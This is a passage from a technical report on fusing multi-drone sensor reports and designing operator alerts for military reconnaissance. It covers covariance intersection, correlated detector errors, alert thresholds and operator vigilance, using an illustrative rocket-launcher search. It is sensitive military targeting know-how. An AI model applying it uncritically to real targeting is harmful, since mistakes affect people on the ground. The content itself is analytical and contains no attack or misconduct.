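The gap between the reported position and the track's predicted position is ν, written as a column of numbers (on a flat map, one for east-west and one for north-south), and νᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. S is the covariance matrix of the gap, a table that gives the size and direction of the expected error. It adds the uncertainty of the prediction to that of the report. Multiplying by the inverse of S, written S⁻¹, works like dividing by the expected error. The result, d², is the squared statistical distance.

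If the errors are equal in all directions, d² is simply the squared gap divided by the sum of the two squared errors. Suppose the track has an error of 20 metres and the new report one of 30 metres, where "error" means the standard deviation in each direction. For a gap of 50 metres:

d² = 50² / (20² + 30²) = 1.9

On a flat map, a limit of 9.2 on d² accepts 99 per cent of correct matches, provided the stated errors are right. In this example, it accepts any report within 109 metres of the track. Reports of two trucks parked 40 metres apart would fall well within the limit (d² = 1.2), so the trucks could appear as one on the map. With errors of 5 metres each, d² would be 32 and the trucks would stay separate.

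Understated errors cause the opposite problem. If both aircraft report an error of 10 metres, the 50-metre gap gives a d² of 12.5, and the system counts one truck as two. So a commander may get a wrong count of the vehicles in the valley even if the detectors have made no mistakes.

Ahmed and Frémont's software assigns each report to the track with the smallest d² within the limit. If no track is within the limit, the report starts a new one. The software deletes a track after a set time without new reports, or sooner if the track's position becomes too uncertain. This suits drones that hover near their targets, but a search aircraft may pass a parked truck only once, and a short time limit would then erase the truck from the map.

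In the nine-minute simulation, Ahmed and Frémont's method never confused one container with another and lost track of one only five times. SORT, a widely used tracker that matches boxes in the picture instead of positions on the map, confused containers 46 times and lost track 142 times. Its median position error was 12.7 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for Ahmed and Frémont's method. AB3DMOT, which also matches positions in space, confused no containers and was almost as accurate as their method, so much of the advantage over SORT probably came from using positions. The detector found practically every container, so this test was much easier than tracking a column of trucks under trees.

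### Merging positions

Once the software has matched two reports, it gives more weight to the more precise one. If their errors are independent, it adds their information:

P⁻¹ = Pₐ⁻¹ + P_b⁻¹

Pₐ and P_b are the covariance matrices of the two reports, and P is that of the result. In a single direction, each is just the squared error, so errors of 20 and 30 metres combine like this:

1/σ² = 1/20² + 1/30², which gives σ = 16.6 metres

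If the two reported positions are 50 metres apart, the merged position lies about 15 metres from the better one.

#### Counting one report twice

The calculation goes wrong if the two reports come from the same observation. Suppose aircraft 3 locates a truck with an error of 20 metres and sends its report to the ground and to aircraft 4, which forwards it to the ground. If the software treats the two copies as independent, it calculates an error of 14 metres, although the truck has been observed only once. With four copies, it would calculate an error of 10 metres.

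In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues use the term "data incest" for counting the same information more than once. The software can discard exact copies of a report if each report carries its sender and a number, as SAPIENT reports do. But if another aircraft has already merged the report with its own observations, the ground receives a new track that contains the old report. Forsling and colleagues write that recording what went into every track is cumbersome and sometimes impossible.

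Reports based on separate observations can also share errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists using the same map as one cause. For example, if two aircraft use a terrain map that puts the ground too low and view a truck from the same side and angle, both misplace it by the same distance in the same direction. Averaging their reports leaves this error unchanged.

#### Covariance intersection

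A cautious remedy is covariance intersection, which changes the formula to:

P⁻¹ = ωPₐ⁻¹ + (1−ω)P_b⁻¹

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest resulting error. Because the two weights add up to 1, two copies of a report count as only one. The table shows how much accuracy this cautious method loses when the reports are independent.

| Reports (illustrative) | Error if treated as independent | Error with covariance intersection | Correct error |
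|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m and 30 m, independent | 16.6 m | 20 m | 16.6 m |
| One 20 m report, received twice | 14 m | 20 m | 20 m |

For the independent reports, covariance intersection sets ω to 1 and ignores the 30-metre report. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, give a similar one-dimensional example, in which the method keeps only the better estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the lost precision to not knowing how strongly the errors are correlated, and treats this loss as a reason to measure the correlation.

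Covariance intersection improves the position estimate when the reports are precise in different directions. Suppose one aircraft locates a truck to within 10 metres east-west but only 40 metres north-south, and another, looking from the side, does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of 13.7 metres in both directions, while treating the reports as independent would give 9.7 metres. The planner should therefore improve the estimate by sending the second aircraft to look from a different side.

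In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that covariance intersection gives the tightest guaranteed limit on the error when combining two estimates if nothing is known about how their errors are related. Another method may do better with three or more estimates. *Distributed Multi-Target Tracking for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2020) criticises covariance intersection as often extremely conservative, especially in large networks. Overstated errors affect the count as well as the position, because they make the gating test more likely to merge two separate trucks.

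The guarantee also depends on each aircraft reporting its own error accurately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems*, simulated mobile-phone networks that use their base stations as radars to track a drone. When the drone manoeuvred much more than the trackers assumed, their 95 per cent range contained its true position and speed only 66 per cent of the time. Recalibrating the trackers raised this to 90 per cent but did not measurably improve the position estimates.

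Li and colleagues also tested fusion directly by varying how much of the error two tracks shared, with ten runs of 500 samples at each level. Fusion that assumed independence increasingly understated its error as the shared part grew. Covariance intersection remained conservative at every level, and its stated range contained the true value more than 95 per cent of the time. Averaging the two positions and their covariances was similarly conservative. The errors were artificial, so the test confirms how the formulas behave but not how much error real aircraft share.

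Ahmed and Frémont also used covariance intersection. The merged tracks had a median error of 3.5 metres, no better than the 3.3 metres they reported for tracking. This is probably because the planner had mostly sent the drones to different containers, which left little to combine. The eight-aircraft search would have the same limitation, because a plan that avoids looking at anything twice produces fewer overlapping observations to merge.

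### Merging identities

The software also has to combine what the aircraft report about an object's type. Suppose that 1 per cent of the truck-sized vehicles in the valley are rocket launchers, so the odds that any one of them is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector reports a launcher for 80 per cent of real launchers and for 4 per cent of other vehicles. Each detection then multiplies the odds by 80/4, or 20. If two aircraft report a launcher and their errors are independent, the odds are:

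1/99 × 20 × 20 = 4.04

Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, and a detector is 20 times as likely to flag a given target as a given non-target. If two aircraft flag the same vehicle and their errors are independent, the odds that it is a target are about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If both aircraft run the same detector and always make the same mistakes, the second report adds no information, and the odds are only 20 to 99, or 17 per cent.

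| Who reports a launcher (illustrative) | Launchers, out of 100 | Other vehicles, out of 9,900 | Chance that a reported vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| Two aircraft with independent errors | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Two aircraft that make the same mistakes | 80 | 396 | 17% |

The second aircraft clears most of the 396 vehicles that the first mistook for launchers if the two make independent errors, but none if they make the same errors. Real aircraft would fall in between. If the second aircraft confirmed 90 per cent of the real launchers and repeated half of the false alarms, the chance that a vehicle flagged by both was a launcher would be 27 per cent. That is much closer to the 17 per cent for identical errors than to the 80 per cent for independent ones.

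Requiring two reports before showing an object can also hide real launchers. If the aircraft make independent errors, the operator would see 64 of the 100 launchers instead of 80. If their errors are identical, the rule would look like a safeguard but would remove no false alarms and lose no additional launchers.

#### How often detectors make the same mistakes

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors on driving-simulator images, 2,000 from each of five cameras mounted on a car. They counted both missed and false objects as errors. One detector using the central camera was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects. If a second source were wrong equally often but independently, both would be wrong on only about 4 per cent.

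| What Nagao and Machida combined | Objects on which all were wrong |
|---|---|
| One detector, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| One detector, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two closely related detectors (YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n), one camera | 15.6% |
| Two different detectors (YOLOv8n and RT-DETR), one camera | 9.6% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Adding one different detector helped as much as adding four more cameras. Two versions from the same family of detectors shared about as many errors as one detector with two cameras. These figures are the best case because they count an object as correct if any detector got it right. A real system would still have to choose which detector's result to use.

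Aircraft viewing a truck from opposite sides would probably share fewer errors than cameras 30 centimetres apart. One aircraft might see under a net that hides the truck from the other. The percentages mix misses with false alarms and come from street scenes, so they cannot be used directly in the launcher calculation. They still support treating two reports from the same detector as much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

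Detectors bought from different companies may still make the same errors. Models with different designs are likely to share errors if their makers train them on the same data or build them on the same large base model, according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Some objects, such as a dummy launcher built to look real from the air, are also hard for any detector. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites research from the 1980s which found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs because those inputs were difficult for all of them.

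A different kind of sensor is more likely to provide independent evidence. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection and Tracking* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a radar and a network of radio receivers tracked a flying drone. Removing unstable long-range radar measurements left 22.7 per cent of the drone's flight path without radar coverage, and the receivers could help fill the gap. In the search, a thermal camera might distinguish a working truck from a painted dummy that had fooled two ordinary cameras.

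Different types of sensors can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay the data before fusion. If all eight aircraft receive the same faulty software update, using different cameras will not prevent these faults.

### Fusion on the ground or on the aircraft

With central fusion, all the aircraft send their reports to one computer, usually on the ground, which matches and merges them. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby name optimal estimation as the main benefit of this approach. SAPIENT deliberately keeps fusion at the centre. Thomas and colleagues explain that each module has only one type of sensor so that no merging happens earlier. The disadvantage of central fusion is that the combined picture stops updating if the central computer fails or loses its links.

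*Autonomous Unmanned Heterogeneous Vehicles for Persistent Monitoring* (Lappas, Shin and colleagues, 2022) describes an outdoor demonstration of sensor fusion with 7 to 10 air and ground vehicles guarding a mock military site. In the design, ground sensors raise the alarm and drones check it, which gives the guards evidence from two kinds of sensor.

In distributed fusion, the aircraft exchange reports or tracks, and each builds its own picture. In *Operating a multiplicity of remote sensors in contested comms*, a Thales UK analysis, Sykes (2022) expects this to cope better with lost links than central fusion, but perhaps to perform less well. An aircraft that loses its link can continue a task only if it carries the necessary data, so each aircraft in the search would need a copy of the shared picture. An enemy who recovered a crashed aircraft might then learn what all eight had found.

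The extra radio traffic depends on how the aircraft share the data. In the example from the previous section, each of the eight aircraft sends 40 kilobits of reports a second, so a central computer receives 320 kilobits a second. If one broadcast reaches every aircraft, sharing the reports needs at most the same 320 kilobits a second. If each aircraft has to send a separate copy to each of the other seven, the total is about 2.2 megabits a second, still far less than eight video streams need.

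Aircraft can save transmission capacity by sending less about each object, but this makes the combined result worse. Ahmed and Frémont's drones track both position and speed but send only the position and its covariance, which takes 9 numbers per container instead of 27. The design is a compromise in which each drone does its own tracking and the vessel merges the tracks.

Sensors can locate a target more accurately by sharing probabilities for where it might be, which takes slightly more data than sharing a finished estimate. *Bayesian Probability Fusion for Multi-AP Collaborative Sensing in Mobile Networks* (2025) describes an outdoor test in which ground radio stations tracked a drone that recorded its own position to within centimetres. Combining the stations' probabilities cut the error by 41 per cent compared with combining their finished estimates, and by 9 per cent compared with combining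 the signals themselves, which required sending more data.

#### When the group splits

*Distributed State Estimation for Vision-Based Cooperative Slung Load Transportation in GPS-Denied Environments* (2026) simulated drones carrying a load together and cut all links between them 20 seconds into each run, restoring them at 40 seconds. Each drone continued with its own estimate during the break. Position errors grew noticeably, and the uncertainty shrank again after the links returned. But all the drones were tracking the same load, so they did not have to work out which objects matched after the break.

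Restoring communications does not always restore a useful shared picture. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) simulated three robots following three targets near a zone that disrupted communications. With the standard method, all three robots had recovered from the disruption by the end of the test, but their estimates of the targets' positions were still not useful. The adaptive method had a recovered robot broadcast its information to the others.

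In the illustrative search, suppose that jamming splits the aircraft into two groups of four just after aircraft 3 has reported a possible launcher by the bridge. Both groups keep a copy of the track. Ten minutes later, one group detects a launcher at a farm 2 kilometres away. When the groups reconnect, the software must determine whether there are two launchers or one that has moved. If it assumes the launcher stayed parked, it will show two. If it allows for driving, the launcher could be almost anywhere in the valley, and the gating test would accept nearly any match.

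The software can also count the old report twice. If it treats the two groups' copies as independent, its estimated position error for the object by the bridge falls from 20 metres to 14, and the estimated chance that the object is a launcher rises from 17 per cent to 80, without any new observation. Armies that share tracks between national servers, as in the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, would face the same risk if one country merged a track and sent it back.

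A mission can postpone fusion until the aircraft return. In *Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Bearing-Only Localization in GPS Denied Environments* (2026), several drones locate one target without exchanging information in flight. The planner divides the initial information among them so that none of it is counted twice, and a vessel combines their estimates after they return. The drones need no links to one another, but the combined estimate comes too late to trigger an alert during the flight.

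### What the operator sees

The operator usually sees the combined result as one symbol on the map, such as a launcher marked "80%". The operator interprets the figure the same way each time, but very different evidence can produce it. The table assumes software that treats every report as independent and counts only reports of a launcher.

| What lies behind the symbol (illustrative) | Confidence shown | Better estimate |
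|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with independent errors reported a launcher | 80% | 80% |
| Two aircraft that make the same mistakes reported it | 80% | 17% |
| One report arrived by two routes | 80% | 17% |
| Two aircraft with independent errors reported it, but a third looked and found nothing | 80% | 46% |
| Two aircraft with independent errors reported it 20 minutes ago | 80% | 80% at the time, but it may have left |

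The fourth row shows why aircraft should also report finding nothing. The example detector misses 20 per cent of launchers and correctly reports no launcher for 96 per cent of other vehicles. A third aircraft that finds nothing therefore multiplies the 4 to 1 odds of a launcher by 20/96, which makes them slightly less than even.

The merged position can also hide disagreement between the reports. If their errors are 20 and 30 metres, the standard formula gives a merged error of 16.6 metres whether the reported positions are 5 metres apart or 100. At 100 metres, d² is 7.7, which still passes the gating test, and the map shows a truck where neither aircraft saw one. The software could flag the poor match because it has already calculated d², but an ordinary map symbol does not show it.

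An old report causes less trouble if the software keeps increasing the estimated position error and the display shows it, for example as a growing circle. A truck that can drive at 36 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 1.2 kilometres of its reported position after two minutes. A symbol that stays the same size makes the truck's position look more precise than it is.

The missing details need very little radio capacity. Li and colleagues' track summaries carry a time and a source, and SAPIENT's central database holds the individual detections as well as the merged tracks. A display could therefore add a short label such as "2 aircraft, same detector, last seen 10:07", which would warn the operator not to rely too heavily on the 80 per cent figure. To do this after several rounds of merging, the software would have to keep the list of original sources with the track.

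## How alerts are produced and where they draw the operator's attention

A fused track can sit on the operator's map for an hour without anyone looking at it. The software sends an alert only when an object passes a series of tests. The operator gets no alert for some real vehicles if the tests are too strict, and is distracted from everything else by false alarms if they are too loose.

### From a detector score to an alert

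In the illustrative search, the detector on aircraft 3 gives a truck beside the bridge a confidence score of 0.7. The software compares this with a threshold of, say, 0.6. Because sunlight on a metal roof can look like a truck for a moment, the software also applies a persistence rule, which requires high scores in several frames.

Aircraft 3 can search about twelve frames while the truck is in view. Suppose a real truck scores above the threshold in half of the frames and a shiny roof does so in a tenth, with each frame independent of the others. A rule requiring at least four high scores passes 93 per cent of trucks and 2.6 per cent of roofs. Requiring at least six rejects almost every roof but also rejects 39 per cent of trucks.

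Priority rules then rank the remaining objects by type, location and behaviour. A rocket launcher might outrank a truck, and a truck beside the convoy's road might outrank one 5 kilometres away. The laser scanners in Thomas and colleagues' base-protection system could raise an alarm when a person crossed a boundary, loitered by a fence or ran in certain areas.

Outside intelligence can change how alerts are ranked. If another unit intercepts a radio signal from a wood near the bridge, the operator might move alerts from that wood to the top, lower the alert threshold there or send an aircraft back. If headquarters adds a vehicle type to its list, an object that an aircraft reported an hour ago may now need an alert. SAPIENT's thermal cameras already accepted such orders, including ones limited to part of their view.

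*Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams*, an MIT report by Almirao, da Silva and colleagues (2007), describes how operators handle alerts in a scenario where three operators each supervise several drones searching ahead of a convoy. When recognition software on a drone finds a possible target, the operator sees an alert, examines the picture, decides whether the object is a target and classifies it. The operator then sends the result to the mission commander and to a separate strike team. If the operator takes too long to start, the system sends the alert again. The researchers derived these steps from an analysis of the job and did not test them in the report.

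Some systems make an alert gradually harder to ignore. In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), an indicator turns yellow as a score approaches a threshold. When the score crosses it, the indicator turns red and a single chime sounds. If the score stays past it for more than 10 seconds, a prompt flashes. The operator can move the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 with a slider.

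### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a detector can tell two things apart from how readily it reports one of them. A detector is right when it flags a target (a hit) or does not flag a harmless object. It is wrong when it does not flag a target (a miss) or flags a harmless object (a false alarm). The hit rate H, also called sensitivity, is the share of targets it flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless objects it flags.

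The theory measures a detector's ability to tell the two apart like this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the standard version of the theory, moving the threshold changes H and F together but leaves d′ the same. To get more hits without more false alarms, an army needs a better detector or better pictures.

Suppose each of the eight aircraft examines 1,000 objects an hour, and 8 of the 8,000 objects matter. With a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the number of alerts an hour is:

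0.95 × 8 + 0.01 × 7,992 = 7.6 + 79.9, or about 88

Only 7.6 of these alerts, or 9 per cent, are real. The detector classifies 99 per cent of all objects correctly, but there are 999 harmless objects for every one that matters, so a small error rate produces far more false alarms than hits. The table compares this setting with two stricter ones, assuming each alert takes 30 seconds to check.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alerts an hour | Share that are real | Real objects missed an hour | Share of the hour spent checking |
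|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 88 | 9% | 0.4 | 73% |
| Medium | 89% | 0.35% | 35 | 20% | 0.9 | 29% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 14 | 44% | 1.6 | 12% |

All three rows have a d′ of about 4, so they could describe one detector at three thresholds. Lowering the threshold from high to low finds 1.2 more real objects an hour but adds 72 false alarms, so each additional find takes about half an hour of checking. A commander might readily spend that time to find a rocket launcher but not an empty truck.

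The operator may not have half an hour for the checks. Using the illustrative times given earlier, keeping eight aircraft on task takes up 73 per cent of the operator's time, so adding the checks at the low threshold would require almost an hour and a half of work every hour. Even at the high threshold, the total is 85 per cent, which is above the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer.

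An overloaded operator who can set the alert threshold with a slider can reduce the workload by raising it. The false alarms stop at once, but the screen doesn't show that the system now misses 1.6 real objects an hour instead of 0.4.

#### Ranked and grouped alerts

The system could rank the 88 alerts, interrupting the operator only with the 14 that pass the high threshold and listing the other 73 for quieter moments (the counts don't add up to 88 because of rounding). Only about one in 61 of the listed objects would be real, so spending 30 seconds on each would be a poor use of time. If a five-second glance at a snapshot were enough to dismiss most of them, the whole list would take about six minutes an hour. Ranking therefore helps most when the list shows pictures that the operator can judge quickly.

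Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, recommend ranking alerts by both severity and confidence, grouping those that arrive close together, and suppressing rapid repeats about the same track. In trials of systems that detect hostile drones, they found that alerts worked best when uncertain or unimportant ones stayed unobtrusive. Their lessons come from several manufacturers' systems, but they do not report how much time each change saved or how many drones operators overlooked because of it.

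Grouping would turn a column of ten vehicles into one alert instead of ten. But if nine are trucks and one is a launcher, labeling the group by its most common type would hide the most important vehicle.

### Watching without alerts

Even with the false alarms, an operator watching eight video feeds would probably do worse without alerts. At 8,000 objects an hour, the operator would have 0.45 seconds for each one. In the illustrative search, a truck stays in view for about 14 seconds, and an operator who divided attention equally between the feeds would look at the right one for less than two of those seconds. With alerts at the low threshold, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of 88 objects.

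Warden, Wickens and Rehberg (2023) describe unaided visual search as slow and error-prone, and misses as common. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army Research Laboratory review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes a simulation by Galster and colleagues with four, six or eight drones. Participants generally chose the right targets regardless of the number of drones, but did significantly worse on a secondary monitoring task with eight. How busy they felt depended more on the number of targets than on the number of drones, which suggests that the rate of alerts may matter more than the size of the group.

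People also become less watchful over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Thomas and colleagues write that after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous watching, people typically notice suspicious events less often or more slowly. Adding cameras without adding people makes this decline worse.

#### Two hours with four aircraft

Alerts change what the operator has to watch, but they don't prevent fatigue. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated aircraft for two hours, and deliberately kept the workload light, at about two tasks a minute.

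In the harder of the two main tasks, participants looked at still pictures of tanks. Software marked the tanks it classified as enemies, and participants had 20 seconds to decide whether the marking was right. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length. The software's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other.

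With the less reliable software, participants' accuracy on the tank pictures held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below the starting level, a very large drop. With the more reliable software, the largest drop was about half that size. Participants could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, which may explain the late recovery.

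The decline began later than the usual 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps because participants switched between different tasks. In the second half of the session, they also let more pictures time out without opening them. On the tank pictures, participants agreed with the software less and less, even when it was right most of the time. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more, and suggest that judging its recommendations may have felt like one more task to drop.

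The participants were students with an hour's training, and no lives depended on their answers, so trained soldiers might keep up their performance for longer. But real missions can last much longer than two hours. Wohleber and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which the decline disappeared when people could act on what they detected, by destroying the threat with a mouse click. Being able to send an aircraft for a closer look might help a reconnaissance operator in the same way, though that simulation did not test this.

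### What people overlook beside an alert

An alert directs attention to one place, and the operator can then overlook something more important next to it. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Their sixteen participants, half of them from the Army, each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines.

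A simulated helmet display showed an arrow pointing towards every tank and half of the mines. Once the object was in view, the arrow changed into a marker. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue and was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and they made the device contrast more strongly with the background.

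People found mines much faster with a cueing arrow than without one, and were about as accurate either way. They found the tanks and soldiers almost every time, but found the nuclear device in only 72 per cent of the scenes where it was near an uncued soldier and 53 per cent of those where it was near a cued tank.

Part of this drop may come from the experiment's design. Participants reported only one object in each scene, so someone who followed the arrow straight to the tank stopped searching early. Every tank also had an arrow and no soldier did, so the effect of the arrow is hard to separate from the effect of the object. Still, an operator with more alerts waiting has a similar reason to stop searching a picture after confirming a truck.

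In the illustrative search, that picture might also contain a launcher under a net, which the detector missed. The operator could look over the rest of each picture for five seconds before closing it. This would take just over a minute an hour at the high threshold and about seven minutes at the low threshold. Yeh and colleagues did not test such a rule, so its benefit is unknown, but it takes little time when there are few alerts.

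Advice about future problems can capture an operator's attention in the same way as an alert about an object. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators fixated on recommended schedule changes and lost track of their aircraft.

#### Cues that depend on where the operator looks

A system can also delay a cue until the operator seems to need it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each commanded a simulated mission in which three computer-controlled operators used drones to look for missiles along a convoy's route. An eye tracker followed the participant's gaze on the main map. The display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box if the participant had not looked at a critical change within three seconds. Critical changes included the loss of a drone and the convoy entering a missile's range.

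Participants did one session with the cues and one without, in varying order. Twice in each session, the researchers took participants away to do other tasks, then brought them back just as they had to make a decision. They performed significantly better with the cues. In interviews, 88 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the cues, so they may have taken them for ordinary changes in the display.

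The experiment compared gaze-dependent cues with no cues. It had no session in which the cues always appeared, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the eye tracking. The software also had information about every critical event, whereas search software has information only about the objects it has detected.

Zhou (2026), in *Attune*, describes a tool that records where someone looks while supervising several robots, then plays the recording back so they can explain each shift of gaze. The patterns varied between operators, so people probably need different amounts of help. Zhou also notes that designers still lack experimental guidance on how a robot's own behaviour should attract, hold or release attention. For example, a search aircraft that circles over every possible find may keep an operator watching longer than the find warrants.

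### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and assuming that all is well when there is no alert "reliance". People comply more slowly or not at all after enough false alarms. If the system misses enough events, they stop relying on it and start checking for themselves.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, reported two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone along a series of legs, searched for targets and watched instruments for system failures. An automatic aid warned them of the failures. False alarms from the aid were associated with poorer performance at dealing with failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks.

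In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to compare four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance. An operator who expects misses spends more time looking at the instruments, which leaves less time for watching the ground.

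Later experiments found that false alarms harm performance more widely than misses do. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which false alarms hurt performance on the alerted task more than misses did, and on the other tasks at least as much. The experimenters thought that false alarms had reduced trust in the whole system, including when it gave no alert. In another experiment, people controlling two or four simulated drones responded more slowly with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, although both aids were right 60 per cent of the time.

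This does not necessarily favour a high threshold, because participants in the experiments had instruments that let them see failures the aid had missed. In a search, the operator may never find out that the aircraft have missed a launcher, and so would have no reason to start checking more carefully. Misses would then do less harm to the operator's other work, but the launcher would remain undetected.

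Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies and estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. The illustrative detector is right about 99 per cent of objects, well above that level, but at the low threshold 91 per cent of its alerts are false. An operator who sees only the alerts would find it very unreliable. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use for predicting how operators will respond unless it comes with the number of objects and the share that matter.

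#### False alarms that make sense

People are more forgiving of an unnecessary alert when they can see why it appeared. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lees and Lee in which legitimate alerts that required no action increased people's trust and made them more likely to respond to later alerts. An alert about an army truck that turns out to be friendly therefore probably damages the operator's trust less than one about a haystack, even though neither helps the commander.

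A snapshot with each alert would let the operator see the difference. Doroftei and colleagues recommend putting the latest picture, a short track history and other evidence in one place, and giving a short reason when the software changes an object's classification. In their experience, operators then second-guessed the system less. Operators can also check the system too little, a danger known as automation bias.

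The same threshold may not suit every operator. In a study by Chen and Terrence, people who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did worse when the system gave false alarms, because they stopped using the alerts. People who rated themselves as poor at it relied on the alerts too much, so they did worse when the system missed objects. An army could let operators choose their own thresholds, but each operator should then know how many real objects the system is likely to miss at that setting.

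### Returning to an interrupted task

An operator who opens an alert stops watching the rest of the search. This happens about every four minutes at the high threshold and every 41 seconds at the low threshold. While the operator checks a picture for 30 seconds, another aircraft may lose its link or a track may leave the search area.

People are bad at noticing such changes afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitored video from a drone and a ground robot. Occasionally, the symbol of a target they had already found moved on the map. Participants rarely noticed, particularly when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. In another study, pilots noticed only about 30 per cent of the changes that should have made them revise a flight plan.

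The simplest aid is to cover less of the screen. When Ratwani and colleagues reduced the window of the interrupting task by about 75 per cent, people resumed their main task significantly faster. Eye tracking showed that they were also better at returning to where they had left off. For the search operator, this would mean opening a snapshot in a small window beside the map instead of over it.

Other aids show what changed while the operator was not watching. St. John and colleagues tested two such aids by blanking a simulated naval display of about 50 aircraft for 30 or 120 seconds. One aid listed the changes in a table, and selecting an entry showed it on the map. People did worse with the other aid, a video replay of the missed period, than with the table or with no aid.

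Scott and colleagues thought a better replay might work. They tried one that ran at ten times normal speed and another that let people select bookmarked events on a timeline. Both helped, especially when the task was difficult. With the faster replay, the operator could review what happened during a 30-second check in three seconds. After a longer absence, a list of changes might be quicker, since the operator could skip unimportant events.

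In the counter-drone trials, Doroftei and colleagues gave each track a narrow timeline showing when the sensors detected it, lost it and found it again. They found that this helped operators reconstruct events after an interruption. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds also helped operators recover the tracks of objects that had passed behind something.

### When earlier alerts decide where the aircraft look

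Alerts and outside intelligence also determine where the aircraft go next. Concentrating on one place can be reasonable. Suppose the intercepted radio signal means that 1 in 100 objects in the wood matter, rather than 1 in 1,000. At the low threshold, 49 per cent of alerts from the wood would be real, instead of 9 per cent. Checking them would be a much better use of the operator's time, and it would make sense to lower the threshold there or send another aircraft.

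Each aircraft sent to the wood leaves another area unsearched. In Almirao and colleagues' scenario, the mission commander can ask for a drone to move to another area, and the operator has to plan and confirm the new route. In the illustrative search, a five-minute diversion leaves 3 square kilometres without a camera overhead during those minutes.

The results of one diversion can seem to justify the next. Suppose the northern and southern halves of the search area contain the same mixture of objects, and four aircraft search each half. The operator sees a cluster of early alerts in the north, which may be due to chance, and moves two aircraft there from the south. The operator then lowers the alert threshold in the north and raises it in the south. The table shows the alerts in one hour under each arrangement.

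| Arrangement (illustrative) | Alerts in the north | Alerts in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Four aircraft in each half, low threshold | 44 | 44 |
| Six in the north and two in the south, low threshold | 66 | 22 |
| Six in the north at the low threshold, two in the south at the high one | 66 | 4 |

With the last arrangement, 94 per cent of alerts come from the north, although vehicles of interest are just as common in the south. Checking every alert would not reveal this, because confirmed finds are also more frequent in the north, at 5.7 an hour compared with 1.6 in the south. An operator could easily conclude that the early cluster of alerts showed where most of the vehicles were, and send yet another aircraft north.

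Dividing the finds by the number of objects examined removes most of this illusion. The aircraft confirm 0.95 finds per 1,000 objects in the north and 0.8 in the south, and the remaining gap comes from the different thresholds. The operator's display should therefore show how thoroughly the aircraft have searched each area as well as where the alerts came from. Almirao and colleagues write that an operator's map needs to show searched and unsearched areas, among other things. In the illustrative search, the map could also show the threshold in use and the time since the last pass.

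#### Reserving time for other places

A force could also set aside one of the eight aircraft to search wherever the others have not looked recently, regardless of alerts. That aircraft would need 2 hours 47 minutes to cover the whole area, and the group would lose an eighth of its capacity for everything else. If it found as many vehicles per 1,000 objects as the others did, the operator would have a reason to spread the aircraft out again.

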